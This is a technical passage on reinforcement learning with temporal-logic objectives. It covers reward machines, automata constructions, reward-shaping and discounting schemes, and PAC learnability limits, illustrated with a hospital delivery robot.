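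The main benefit for learning is that one real move can update the estimates for every machine state. Suppose the robot has not yet been to the pharmacy and wanders left from cell 2 to the ward. It receives no reward, and the machine stays in "need medicine". According to the machine, the same move in "need delivery" would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the task. The robot can therefore update Q(2, need delivery, left) as well. With α = 0.5, that estimate rises to 0.5, although the robot has never collected any medicine. This works because the machine state doesn't affect where a move takes the robot.

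Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call these extra updates counterfactual experiences (CRM). The algorithm in the 2018 paper, QRM, uses the same idea but keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. When the estimates are in a table, the two make identical updates. Both converge to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning, because every counterfactual experience follows the environment's true transition probabilities. The extra updates require more computation per move. In the 2018 paper's running example, three office errands have machines with 4, 4 and 5 states, so each move updates 13 Q-functions. With these updates, a robot that passes the office on patrol also improves its estimates for delivering coffee there.

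The 2020 paper tested the idea on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, for a reward of 1,000 per lap minus a small penalty for force. The underlying learner was DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Averaged over 20 runs, DDPG with counterfactual experiences reached 9 laps by the end of training. A hierarchical method (HRM), which trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, reached about 6. DDPG on the plain product did no better than random after 30 million steps.

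HRM completed fewer laps than CRM because each of its policies is trained only to reach the next transition. The cheetah arrived at the turning point at full speed and overshot, whereas with CRM it learned to brake. But Toro Icarte and colleagues found that HRM did better in a second task, where the cheetah ran through four intermediate points to a distant one. HRM got there in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 in some runs. Counterfactual experiences help when the agent happens to do something useful for another stage of the task, but a cheetah that never gets far from the start has no such experiences to reuse.

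### From formulas to machines

A designer can draw a small reward machine by hand, or software can produce one from a formula. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (2018), Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi attached rewards to formulas over finite traces and used the formulas' automata to build an equivalent Markov decision process. In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common format for several variants of LTL, regular expressions and other goal languages, so that researchers don't need a new learning algorithm for each language.

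Their examples come from a game world where the agent gathers materials and builds things. One is to collect wood and iron in any order and then use the factory to make a bridge. Another is to stay in the shed until daylight if it is night. The designer gives each behaviour its own numerical reward. A translator then turns each formula into a deterministic automaton, attaches the reward to the transitions that complete the behaviour, runs the automata side by side and adds up their rewards. Existing tools such as Spot can build the automata. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use Spot, then put a reward of 1 on every accepting transition.

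In the worst case, the deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula of length n can need on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is doubly exponential in n. One exponential comes from building a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. The other comes from making it deterministic, because the new automaton has to track the set of states the old one could be in.

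An automaton can be much larger than the formula it is built from. For example, packages might pass the robot one at a time, each with n marks that are either present or absent. A formula requiring the last package to have the same marks as some earlier one needs only one clause per mark. But any package could be the last, so the automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ combinations have already gone by, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible records. With five marks, there are 32 combinations and about 4.3 billion records.

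The machines in the experiments are nowhere near this size. The one for HalfCheetah's run to the distant point has six states. In practice, machines grow mostly because the agent may do parts of a task in any order. Ten errands in a fixed sequence need 11 states, but ten errands in any order need 2¹⁰ = 1,024, one for each set of errands already done. In one of the 2020 experiments, the agent has to touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, and it may interleave the three pairs. Each pair has three stages, which makes 27 combinations. For tasks with too many machine states to update at every step, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested updating a random subset. Researchers chose all these tasks partly because they are manageable, so they are weak evidence about the formulas a hospital would have after a year of adding exceptions.

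### When the reward comes too rarely

A robot that moves at random from cell 3 reaches the pharmacy before the wet floor with probability 3/5, and from the pharmacy it always reaches the ward eventually, so it completes 60% of its deliveries without having learned anything. In a corridor this short, a single reward at the end is enough to learn from. In a large building, or for a body with many joints, random behaviour may never complete the task, as with DDPG on the plain product. According to Shao, the LTL learning methods that guarantee optimal policies use data so inefficiently that they are impractical or intractable.

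One remedy is to give additional rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. The standard technique is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward r with

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Over a whole run, the additions nearly all cancel. The step from t to t + 1 adds γᵗ⁺¹Φₜ₊₁, and the following step subtracts the same amount. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ₀ remains, and Φ₀ depends only on where the run started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

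Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically by running value iteration on the reward machine alone, as if the agent could produce any label at the next step. For the delivery task with γ = 0.9, this gives "need delivery" a value of 1 and "need medicine" a value of 0.9. The potential is the negative of the value, so the robot earns an extra 0.09 for each step it stays in "need medicine" and 0.1 for each step in "need delivery". It now earns 2 for the delivery itself.

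| Behaviour from cell 3 | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| deliver by the shortest route | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| drive straight onto the wet floor | 0 | 0.90 |
| shuttle between cells 3 and 4 forever | 0 | 0.90 |

All three returns rise by 0.9, as predicted. But the robot gets that 0.9 at once for the single step onto the wet floor, ten times as much as for any other step it has taken so far. A robot that hasn't yet discovered the delivery may well be drawn to that step. The designer can't fix this by giving "violated" a lower potential than "done", because the end of the run then leaves a term that doesn't cancel, and the guarantee no longer holds. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out this weakness. In their gridworlds, shaping improved Q-learning and CRM but not HRM, and in the continuous environments it didn't help.

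The other remedy is to reward partial progress and give up the guarantee. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far each automaton state is from acceptance and reward the agent for reducing this distance. They show with a small example that a policy that never finishes the task can then have a higher return than one that does. An agent has 25 steps to collect a blue flag and an orange flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. Each flag brings it one unit closer to acceptance, and γ is 0.9. One policy collects the blue flag at step 10 and then runs out of time, for a return of 0.9⁹ = 0.39. Another collects orange at step 16 and blue at step 20, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ = 0.34.

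Adding a penalty for staying in the same automaton state makes things worse. With the penalty tested, the best candidate policy drives straight to the yellow flag, because failing early stops the penalties.

They solve this by changing the rewards during training. If the success rate is too low after a set number of episodes, the algorithm increases the distance of every automaton state except those closer to acceptance than any the current policy has reached. With an increase of 100, the transition that completes the task earns 101 instead of 1. The policy that collects both flags now has a return of 13.85, while the one that stops at the blue flag still has 0.39. Kwon and colleagues prove that after enough such changes, some policy with the highest return also makes the most progress possible in the environment.

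In experiments covering four environments, with ten trials per method, this approach generally learned faster and ended with better policies than QRM, CRM and HRM with shaping, though QRM and CRM did better in an office with noisy movements. The advantage was largest where the task was impossible to complete, for instance because an obstacle blocked the office. There the score counted subgoals, so it favoured a method that rewards them. Whether such partial progress is worth anything depends on the task. Getting coffee and mail halfway may be better than nothing, but a robot that collects a patient's medicine and then can't deliver it may have done worse than one that left it in the pharmacy.

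### Separating the goals from the dangers

All these rewards compress the automaton into a single number per step. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) instead collects, for each automaton state, the subgoals that would advance the task and the conditions that the agent must not violate in the meantime. The delivery robot's subgoal would be the pharmacy in "need medicine" and the ward in "need delivery", and the safety condition would be ¬w in both.

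The subgoals become part of the agent's input, so the agent can learn from failed attempts. If the robot sets out for the pharmacy and ends up in cell 4, the algorithm can relabel the attempt as a successful trip to cell 4. This technique, called hindsight experience replay, rewards the agent long before it completes the real task.

For safety, the agent learns a separate function that estimates the lowest safety margin it will reach in the rest of the run if it takes a given action now. A negative value means the agent will violate the condition at some point. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected return among those whose estimated margin is positive. When no violation is acceptable, the lowest margin is easier to learn than the total of expected violations, which safe reinforcement learning usually keeps below a limit.

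Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with CRM plus shaping and with the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which learns one policy per subgoal with a large penalty for unsafe steps and plans over these policies. They trained three simulated robots for 5 million steps, with five random seeds each. LOF got 5 million steps for every subgoal policy. The success rates for a four-legged "ant", where g₁ and g₂ are goals and o is a forbidden region, were:

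| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁, then g₂ | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| g₁ and g₂ in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| g₁, always avoiding o | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| avoid o until g₁, then go to g₂ | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| keep looping through g₁ and g₂, always avoiding o | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the loop, a run counted as a success if the ant completed at least one full loop and never entered o. The methods differed most on tasks with a forbidden region. On the two tasks without one, LOF was close behind ACQL with the ant and slightly ahead with a simple point-shaped robot. ACQL can also depend heavily on the random seed. With the point-shaped robot, on the task where the forbidden region stops mattering after g₁, ACQL's success rate was 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8, which is what three perfect seeds and two complete failures would give.

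Both parts of the design improve the success rate. Removing hindsight replay cut it from 91.5% to 12.9% across all the tasks except the loop, and going back to a sum of violations cut it from 75.4% to 4.6% on the tasks with a forbidden region. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a robot arm to visit three points in order without touching the wall or table of a storage cabinet, a task close in form to the delivery formula. The arm succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used the same policy on a real arm.

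The forbidden regions in the comparison were virtual, so only the specification discouraged the robots from going through them, which made it a clean test of the method. Even with ACQL, the ant failed the simplest avoidance task in 15% of runs, a high rate if o stands for a wet hospital floor. ACQL also doesn't fully account for subgoals beyond the current ones, so it may struggle with problems like the two rooms with locking doors, where the right way to reach the blue square depends on what comes after it. And it can only handle formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, a type of automaton for infinite traces. This rules out FG home, the instruction to eventually settle in cell 3 and stay there.

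## How can an agent pursue an objective that never ends?

The delivery ends when the robot reaches the ward with the medicine, but a patrol has no last step. Suppose the robot has to keep visiting both the ward and the pharmacy for as long as it runs, and never touch the wet floor. If a is true in cell 1 and b in cell 5, the objective is

GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G¬w.

We again assume for now that every move succeeds, so a robot that shuttles between cells 1 and 5 satisfies the formula. A patrolling robot can't use progression to decide where to go next, so it needs a different record of its progress and a way to judge an infinite run by that record.

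### An automaton for the patrol

A Büchi automaton reads infinite traces. It has states and transitions like the delivery automaton, but the designer marks some of the transitions as accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. (Some papers mark states instead, which makes no difference to what the automata can express.) The patrol needs three states:

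| State | Next on ∅ | Next on {a} | Next on {b} | Next on {w} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| need a | need a | need b | need a | violated |
| need b | need b | need b | need a (accepting) | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton tracks a and b in turn, and extra visits don't change its state. If the robot keeps returning to the ward before it goes to the pharmacy, the state stays at "need b". If the robot visits both cells infinitely often, the automaton takes the accepting transition infinitely often. If the robot stops visiting one of them, the state eventually stops changing and there are no more accepting transitions.

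The product with the corridor works as before, and a memoryless policy on it is enough. The agent moves left in "need a" and right in "need b". The remaining step is to find a reward that makes a learner prefer this policy.

### Objectives that need a guess

The patrol automaton is deterministic, but no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG home, the instruction to eventually settle in cell 3. Suppose one existed, and let the robot stay home. This trace satisfies the formula, so after some number of steps the automaton takes an accepting transition. The robot then leaves for one step and comes back. If it stayed home from then on, the formula would still be true, so the automaton must eventually take another accepting transition. The robot then leaves again, and so on. The robot never settles, but the resulting trace contains infinitely many accepting transitions, so the automaton wrongly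 accepts it.

One solution is to use a stronger acceptance condition. A deterministic Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets, one good and one bad, and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. These automata can express every LTL formula. In 2014, Sadigh and co-workers turned each pair into a reward function that gives a positive reward for the good set and a negative one for the bad set.

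*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid of four cells to show how rewarding a single Rabin pair can fail. The agent has to settle in either of two target cells and avoid a forbidden one. From the start, the action "go" leads to each target with probability ½, and the agent can then stay there, so it can always succeed. But each target has its own Rabin pair, and the designer has to pick a pair before the run starts. An agent that earns rewards only for the first target will leave the second if it lands there, and risk entering the forbidden cell, so it succeeds with probability 2/3.

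Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. Such an automaton has an initial part without accepting transitions and a final part that is completely deterministic. The only real choice is when, and where, to jump from the one to the other. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe the automaton for this kind of objective. For FG home it has three states:

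- "not settled", where any label is allowed and the agent may jump at any time
- "settled", where every further step at home is accepting
- "failed", which follows the first step away from home after the jump and which the run never leaves.

In the product, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton state and leaves the robot where it is. A robot in cell 3 can jump and then wait there forever. If it jumps in cell 5, its next position can't be home and the attempt fails. For "settle at a or settle at b", the automaton has two jumps, so the agent can wait to see where it randomly ends up before choosing one, which removes the difficulty in the four-cell grid.

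Standard constructions produce such an automaton for every LTL formula. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) gives one that also handles past operators. Its automaton starts by rewriting the formula at each step, much as progression does. The jump is a guess that the formula has stabilised, and about which parts of it will come true infinitely often and which will stay true for good. The deterministic part then checks the guess. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) shows that this is unavoidable, up to constants in the exponent.

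### Which guesses an agent can make

Nondeterministic Büchi automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones, and they can recognize all ω-regular languages, a class of sets of infinite traces that includes everything LTL can express. But even if some choice is acceptable, not every such automaton is suitable. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if some sequence of choices works, even if making those choices would require knowing the future.

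*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes an automaton that must guess the next letter at each step through its choice of transition. It accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, because for any fixed sequence some series of guesses is correct. But if a fair coin produces the letters and an agent has to choose the transitions as it goes, the agent makes n correct guesses in a row with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Its chance of an accepting run is therefore 0, even though every sequence satisfies the objective.

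An automaton is good for MDPs if, for every finite Markov decision process, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability that the trace satisfies the objective. For other automata, the first probability can be lower than the second, but it is never higher, because any trace with an accepting run satisfies the objective. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) presents the condition as a game against nature, in which the player picks both the actions and the automaton's transitions.

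Deterministic automata are trivially good-for-MDPs. Limit-deterministic ones are too, under mild restrictions that the usual constructions meet, because a run in a finite decision process settles, with probability 1, into a set of states that it keeps visiting forever. The agent can wait until it reaches that set before jumping to the automaton's deterministic part, so it doesn't need to foresee random outcomes. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses good-for-MDPs automata to define objectives for agents whose task continues indefinitely.

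An automaton that passes the test can still be hard to learn with. In some constructions, the number of possible jumps is exponential in the size of the original nondeterministic automaton, and a wrong jump can't be undone. A planner with a model can find the right jump by working backwards from the accepting part, but a learner has to try them. Hahn and colleagues therefore also construct "slim" automata, which have at most two successors for a given label. These are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic. Their experiments suggest that learners benefit from automata that allow fewer wrong choices or let the agent correct them later.

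### Two patrols

The obvious reward is 1 for every accepting transition, which from here on counts as a "visit". Suppose an agent in some larger building can choose between two policies. Policy A makes a visit at every step but has a 1% chance per step of getting stuck for good in a place where no more visits are possible. Policy B makes a visit at every fifth step and never gets stuck. If both start with a visit, their discounted returns are

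A: 1/(1 − 0.99γ)  B: 1/(1 − γ⁵).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A earns a return of 9.17 and B earns 2.44, so an agent that maximises return chooses A. But A eventually gets stuck, so it satisfies the objective with probability 0, while B satisfies it with probability 1. At γ = 0.999, A earns about 91 and B about 200, so the agent chooses B. The agent's choice switches at γ ≈ 0.9975, where γ⁴ = 0.99. The designer can't tell whether a discount factor is high enough without knowing the probability of getting stuck, which is unknown in reinforcement learning.

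Sometimes a higher discount factor makes the choice worse. In an example by Voloshin and colleagues, one action guarantees a visit every two steps. The other leads to a visit at every step with probability α, and otherwise to a dead end. The returns are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses the risky action whenever α(1 + γ) is more than 1. For α = 0.9, this happens for every γ above 1/9. Voloshin and colleagues write that no discount factor avoids this behaviour. That is slightly too strong, since a value below 1/9 does, though it would make the agent too short-sighted to be useful for almost anything else.

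The two examples fail for different reasons. Policy A's risk recurs at every step, so an agent that looks far enough ahead notices it. The gamble happens only once, and afterwards the return depends on how often visits occur, which doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied. An agent that maximises its average reward per step also gambles, because it expects 0.9 per step from the gamble and 0.5 from the safe action.

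### A random jump to a sink

In the 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues repair this by adding one new state to the product, a sink that the run never leaves. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, the run jumps to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues normally with probability ζ. The agent's task is to maximise the probability of reaching the sink, and it gets no reward for the accepting transitions themselves.

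A run with infinitely many visits reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart the visits are. A run that would have made only k visits reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which tends to 0 as ζ approaches 1. The probability of reaching the sink is therefore never lower than the true satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of visits before the run settles into its final set of states.

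For policy A, the probability of reaching the sink is (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ).

| ζ | A reaches the sink | B reaches the sink | B's average number of visits until the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 1 | 10,000 |

B now has the higher probability of reaching the sink for every ζ. Hahn and colleagues prove that this holds whenever some policy can satisfy the objective with certainty. Otherwise, ζ has to exceed a threshold below 1 to guarantee that every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective. For instance, if B satisfied the objective only half the time and made no visits in the other half, A would still be more likely to reach the sink at every ζ below about 0.99. The threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities,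 so the learner can't compute it in advance.

Their experiments show that ζ can need to be higher in practice than in theory. In a model called "deferred", one action leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a region that has none. The other action leads to a region where accepting transitions recur forever, but there are none on the way. The second action is certain to succeed, so any ζ should work. But when ζ was low, Q-learning with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps gave the two actions equal value estimates. The resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. The estimates separated only as ζ got closer to 1.

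A high ζ has the drawback of delaying rewards, as the last column of the table suggests. At ζ = 0.9999, policy B takes about 50,000 steps to earn its first reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) that the rewards come very late on average and require long episodes. They propose a shaped reward that amounts to discounting unevenly.

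### Discounting visits more than time

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, discount unevenly by using two factors. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In any other state it receives nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. The two must approach 1 together in such a way that

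(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

Without this condition, the time between visits still affects the return. If the two factors are equal, policy B's return approaches 1/5, the share of steps on which it makes a visit, as the factors approach 1. With the condition, every policy's return approaches its satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that when γ is above some threshold, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability.

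They used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these values, A has a return of 0.503 and B has a return of 0.996. If B still made visits with certainty, but only at every 1,100th step, its return would fall to 0.48 and the agent would choose A. So a pair of discount factors that works in one building can fail in a larger one, and the threshold again depends on what the learner doesn't know. Shao lists choosing such hyperparameters as one of the practical obstacles to these methods.

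In one test, a robot has to check on a baby, return to its charger, and repeat this forever. It also has to avoid a danger zone and notify an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton for this objective has 47 states, and its product with the model of the environment has 940. Q-learning produced a policy that follows these rules and takes a different route depending on whether the baby is awake.

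Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1 because undiscounted Q-learning can get stuck on wrong estimates. This can happen when the agent can stay forever in a loop without visits. If all estimates start at 1, each state in the loop has a neighbour with an estimate of 1, so the update never lowers these states' estimates, even though their true value may be 0. The same problem arises with the sink if the learner maximises the probability of reaching it without discounting.

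Voloshin and colleagues nevertheless set γ to 1 outside the accepting states. In their scheme, eventual discounting, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state and discounts by γ only there, so the n-th visit is worth γⁿ⁻¹ no matter when it happens. At γ = 0.9, A earns 9.17 as before but B earns 10, and at γ = 0.999 they earn about 91 and 1,000. Multiplying these returns by 1 − γ gives exactly the probabilities of reaching the sink with ζ = γ, because a run with k visits scores 1 − γᵏ under both schemes. With eventual discounting, however, the agent gets its reward at the first visit and doesn't have to wait for a random jump to the sink.

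The guarantee here takes the form of a bound. The satisfaction probability of the policy with the highest return falls short of the best possible by at most

2 · ln(1/γ) · m,

where m is the largest expected number of visits, over all policies, on runs that fail. Policy A makes 100 visits on average before it gets stuck. If no policy does worse damage than that, m is 100 and the bound is about 0.2 at γ = 0.999 and 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. With finitely many states and actions, m is finite, so the shortfall goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. In continuous environments m can be infinite, because there may be policies that patrol arbitrarily long before they fail. Voloshin and colleagues speculate that this is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment.

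They also tested the method in continuous environments, including a simple driving simulator where a car has to circle a track forever. Nobody knows how to compute satisfaction probabilities in such environments, so they judged the final policies by looking at the paths those policies produced, which is much weaker evidence than a reader might expect from the theorem.

### Translating the objective into an average reward

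All these schemes require a parameter to be close enough to 1. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) removes this parameter by maximising the limit-average reward, the expected reward per step over the first t steps as t grows without bound.

They first show that rewards on the environment's own transitions can't guarantee that an optimal policy meets the objective. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. A car that goes once and then never moves again has the same long-run average reward as one that never goes, because a single trip doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. So if the first policy is optimal, the second is too, although it violates the objective.

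A reward machine can distinguish the two, but rewarding visits is not enough, as the gamble showed. Le and colleagues' construction uses end components of the product. An end component is a set of states and actions that allows the agent to stay in the set forever and reach any of its states from any other. It is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the objective eventually enters an accepting end component and never leaves.

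Rewarding the agent just for being in an accepting end component isn't enough. In the perfect corridor, the patrol's accepting end component includes all the dry cells, so a robot could move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever and earn the full reward. Le and colleagues therefore select smaller components in which each state has exactly one permitted action. For the patrol, the permitted action is left in "need a" and right in "need b". The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step in the component, including steps that don't visit a or b. If the robot deviates from the permitted action, it earns nothing from then on.

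A run now has a long-run average of 1 if the robot eventually commits to such a component and 0 if it doesn't. Policy B averages 1 because its five-step loop is such a component. Policy A averages 0 because the robot can't remain in its loop when each pass carries a chance of getting stuck. A policy's expected average is at most its satisfaction probability, and some policy has an expected average equal to the highest possible satisfaction probability. Maximising the expected average therefore maximises the satisfaction probability, and a policy within ε of the best average is within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

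This version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the designer doesn't know which are possible, the machine also has to store the set of transitions observed so far, work out the components from that set, and revise them whenever it observes a new transition. A robot that deviates then loses its rewards only until it discovers a new transition. This translation works for every environment with finitely many states and actions and has no unknown parameter, but the machine can be very large. For the patrol, 18 pairs of cells and automaton states, 2 actions and 6 possible next cells give 216 conceivable transitions, so the stored set could be any of up to 2²¹⁶.

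For an agent that has to learn, Le and colleagues bring back the discount factor. They solve a series of discounted problems in which round k uses γ = 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². Because the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, only finitely many rounds fail, with probability 1. From some round on, every successful round produces an optimal policy. This showed that an agent can learn optimal policies for LTL in the limit, which had been an open question. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that round, and no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of samples, as the next section explains.

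Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that the method has no implementation and gives no indication of when it starts to produce optimal policies. They work directly on reaching a target state, the problem that the sink reduces the patrol to. Their algorithm guesses a lower bound on the smallest transition probability, halves that guess at each stage, and from some stage on produces only optimal policies. They express that stage in terms of properties of the environment, such as the gap between the best policies and the rest, but an agent that is still learning doesn't know those properties either.

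### When no patrol can last

Suppose a move left from cell 2 can again carry the robot onto the wet floor, with probability 0.1. Then, as with endless deliveries, the probability of satisfying the endless patrol objective is 0 under every policy, including one that drives the robot straight onto the wet floor.

The repairs then lead to different behaviour. With the sink and ζ = 0.9, the robot patrols, because it reaches the sink with probability 0.47 if it patrols until it slips and with probability 0 if it waits in a dry cell. Under the average-reward translation, no accepting end component exists, so every policy has an average reward of 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. Neither result follows from the formula, which ranks all policies equally.

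A designer in this position has to weaken the objective. Voloshin and colleagues suggest requiring the behaviour for a long but finite time. If the objective is ten visits to the ward without touching the wet floor, the probability of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the robot has a reason to avoid the puddle.

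## Can an agent be guaranteed to learn a temporal objective from experience?

Most reward schemes for endless objectives work only if some parameter is close enough to its limit, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. No better scheme can remove this dependence, because Yang and colleagues proved that for most LTL formulas, even "eventually reach the ward", no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed amount of experience.

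### Probably approximately correct

Bad luck can mislead any learner. A robot may slip three times in a row on the best route and conclude that the route is bad. The standard guarantee therefore allows for some error and is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The learner samples N transitions and outputs a policy π, and with probability at least 1 − δ this policy has

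P_π(φ) ≥ P*(φ) − ε,

where P_π(φ) is the satisfaction probability under π and P*(φ) is the highest that any policy can reach. Suppose the best policy delivers the medicine with probability 0.9, and the designer picks ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Then a training run has to produce a policy that delivers with probability at least 0.85, and it may fail to do so at most one time in ten.

The designer must be able to calculate N before training starts. N may depend on the formula and may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, which are still unknown. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

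Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "Deliver the medicine within 20 steps" is finitary, but the delivery formula, the patrol formula and FG home are not.

### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two mirrored environments, described here as hospital buildings. In each, the robot stands in a lobby g with two doors and pushes one of them at each step. The door opens with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays in the lobby. In the first building, the left door leads to the ward h and the right door to a storeroom q that the robot can never leave. In the second building, the doors are swapped. The objective is F h, and in either building a robot that keeps pushing the correct door reaches the ward with probability 1.

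Until a door opens, the robot's experience is the same in both buildings. The chance that one opens within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| p | Chance that a door opens in 10,000 steps | Steps that any learner needs for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 161 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 1,609 |
| 0.0001 | 63% | about 16,100 |
| one in a million | 1% | 1.6 million |
| one in a billion | 0.001% | 1.6 billion |

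The last column comes from a short argument. Every push that could lead to the ward in one building could lead to the storeroom in the other, so any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. If ε is below ½, no policy is good enough in both. A learner that hasn't seen a door open can only guess, and in at least one of the buildings it guesses wrong at least half the time. Its failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be no more than δ, it needs

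N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

As p approaches 0, this number grows without limit. But the buildings always have three states and two actions, so no N based only on those two counts can be large enough for every p.

A learner that kept pushing until a door opened would eventually learn the answer with probability 1, but the designer can't say in advance when. Letting the learner put the robot in any state wouldn't help either, because the only informative state is the lobby, where the robot already is.

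An agent also cannot be guaranteed to learn "never reach the storeroom", G ¬q, in the same two buildings. The robot eventually leaves the lobby, so it can avoid the storeroom forever only by reaching the ward. The learner can easily recognise a safety violation when it happens, but it has to predict one that it may not have seen.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a trace that repeats forever and has one verdict, but at every point some detour would reverse that verdict. For the delivery formula, one such trace is ∅ at every step. This trace violates the formula, but after any number of idle steps the robot could still satisfy it by visiting the pharmacy and then the ward, provided it stays dry. So one can build the two lobbies again, with a pharmacy and a ward behind one door and an empty room behind the other.

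Finitary formulas avoid this problem because a sufficiently rare event has little effect on the chance of satisfying them. If the robot has to reach the ward within 20 steps and p is one in a million, it succeeds with a probability of only about 0.00002 even if it chooses the correct door. Either choice is then within any reasonable ε of the best.

Yang and colleagues tested existing methods by running 15 algorithms, which combined five reward schemes with three learning rules, including Q-learning. They counted a learned policy as good if its satisfaction probability was within 0.1 of the best. In the two-door environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each p, the chance of learning a good policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. The results were similar in a grid world with "sticky"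 cells. Yang and colleagues had chosen learning rates and other settings that let every algorithm converge within 100,000 steps, but a designer who doesn't know p can't tell how long to run them.

### Discounted rewards can't stand in for the formula

Since discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, one could translate the formula into such a reward and learn that instead. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies when this is possible. The designer may choose the reward and discount factor using the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities. The translation preserves optimality if, for any transition probabilities, every policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

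They prove that no such translation exists even for "eventually reach b". Their counterexample uses the same four-state layout as the earlier example, in which the agent chooses between a direct but risky action and a waiting state. In that example, with γ = 0.9, waiting had the higher return only if the chance of leaving the waiting state was above 1/9 per step. In general the threshold is (1 − γ)/γ, which falls as γ rises but stays above zero for every γ < 1.

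The proof covers every other discounted reward too. Suppose first that the direct action always reaches the goal and the agent can never leave the waiting state. A correct reward must give the direct action a higher return, by some margin c. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all further rewards together are worth at most c/2. Now suppose instead that the agent can leave the waiting state for the goal, but so rarely that it is almost certainly still there at step t, and that the direct action fails with a tiny probability. The returns change so little that the direct action still has the higher one. But waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, and the direct action doesn't. The argument holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, so a reward machine doesn't help.

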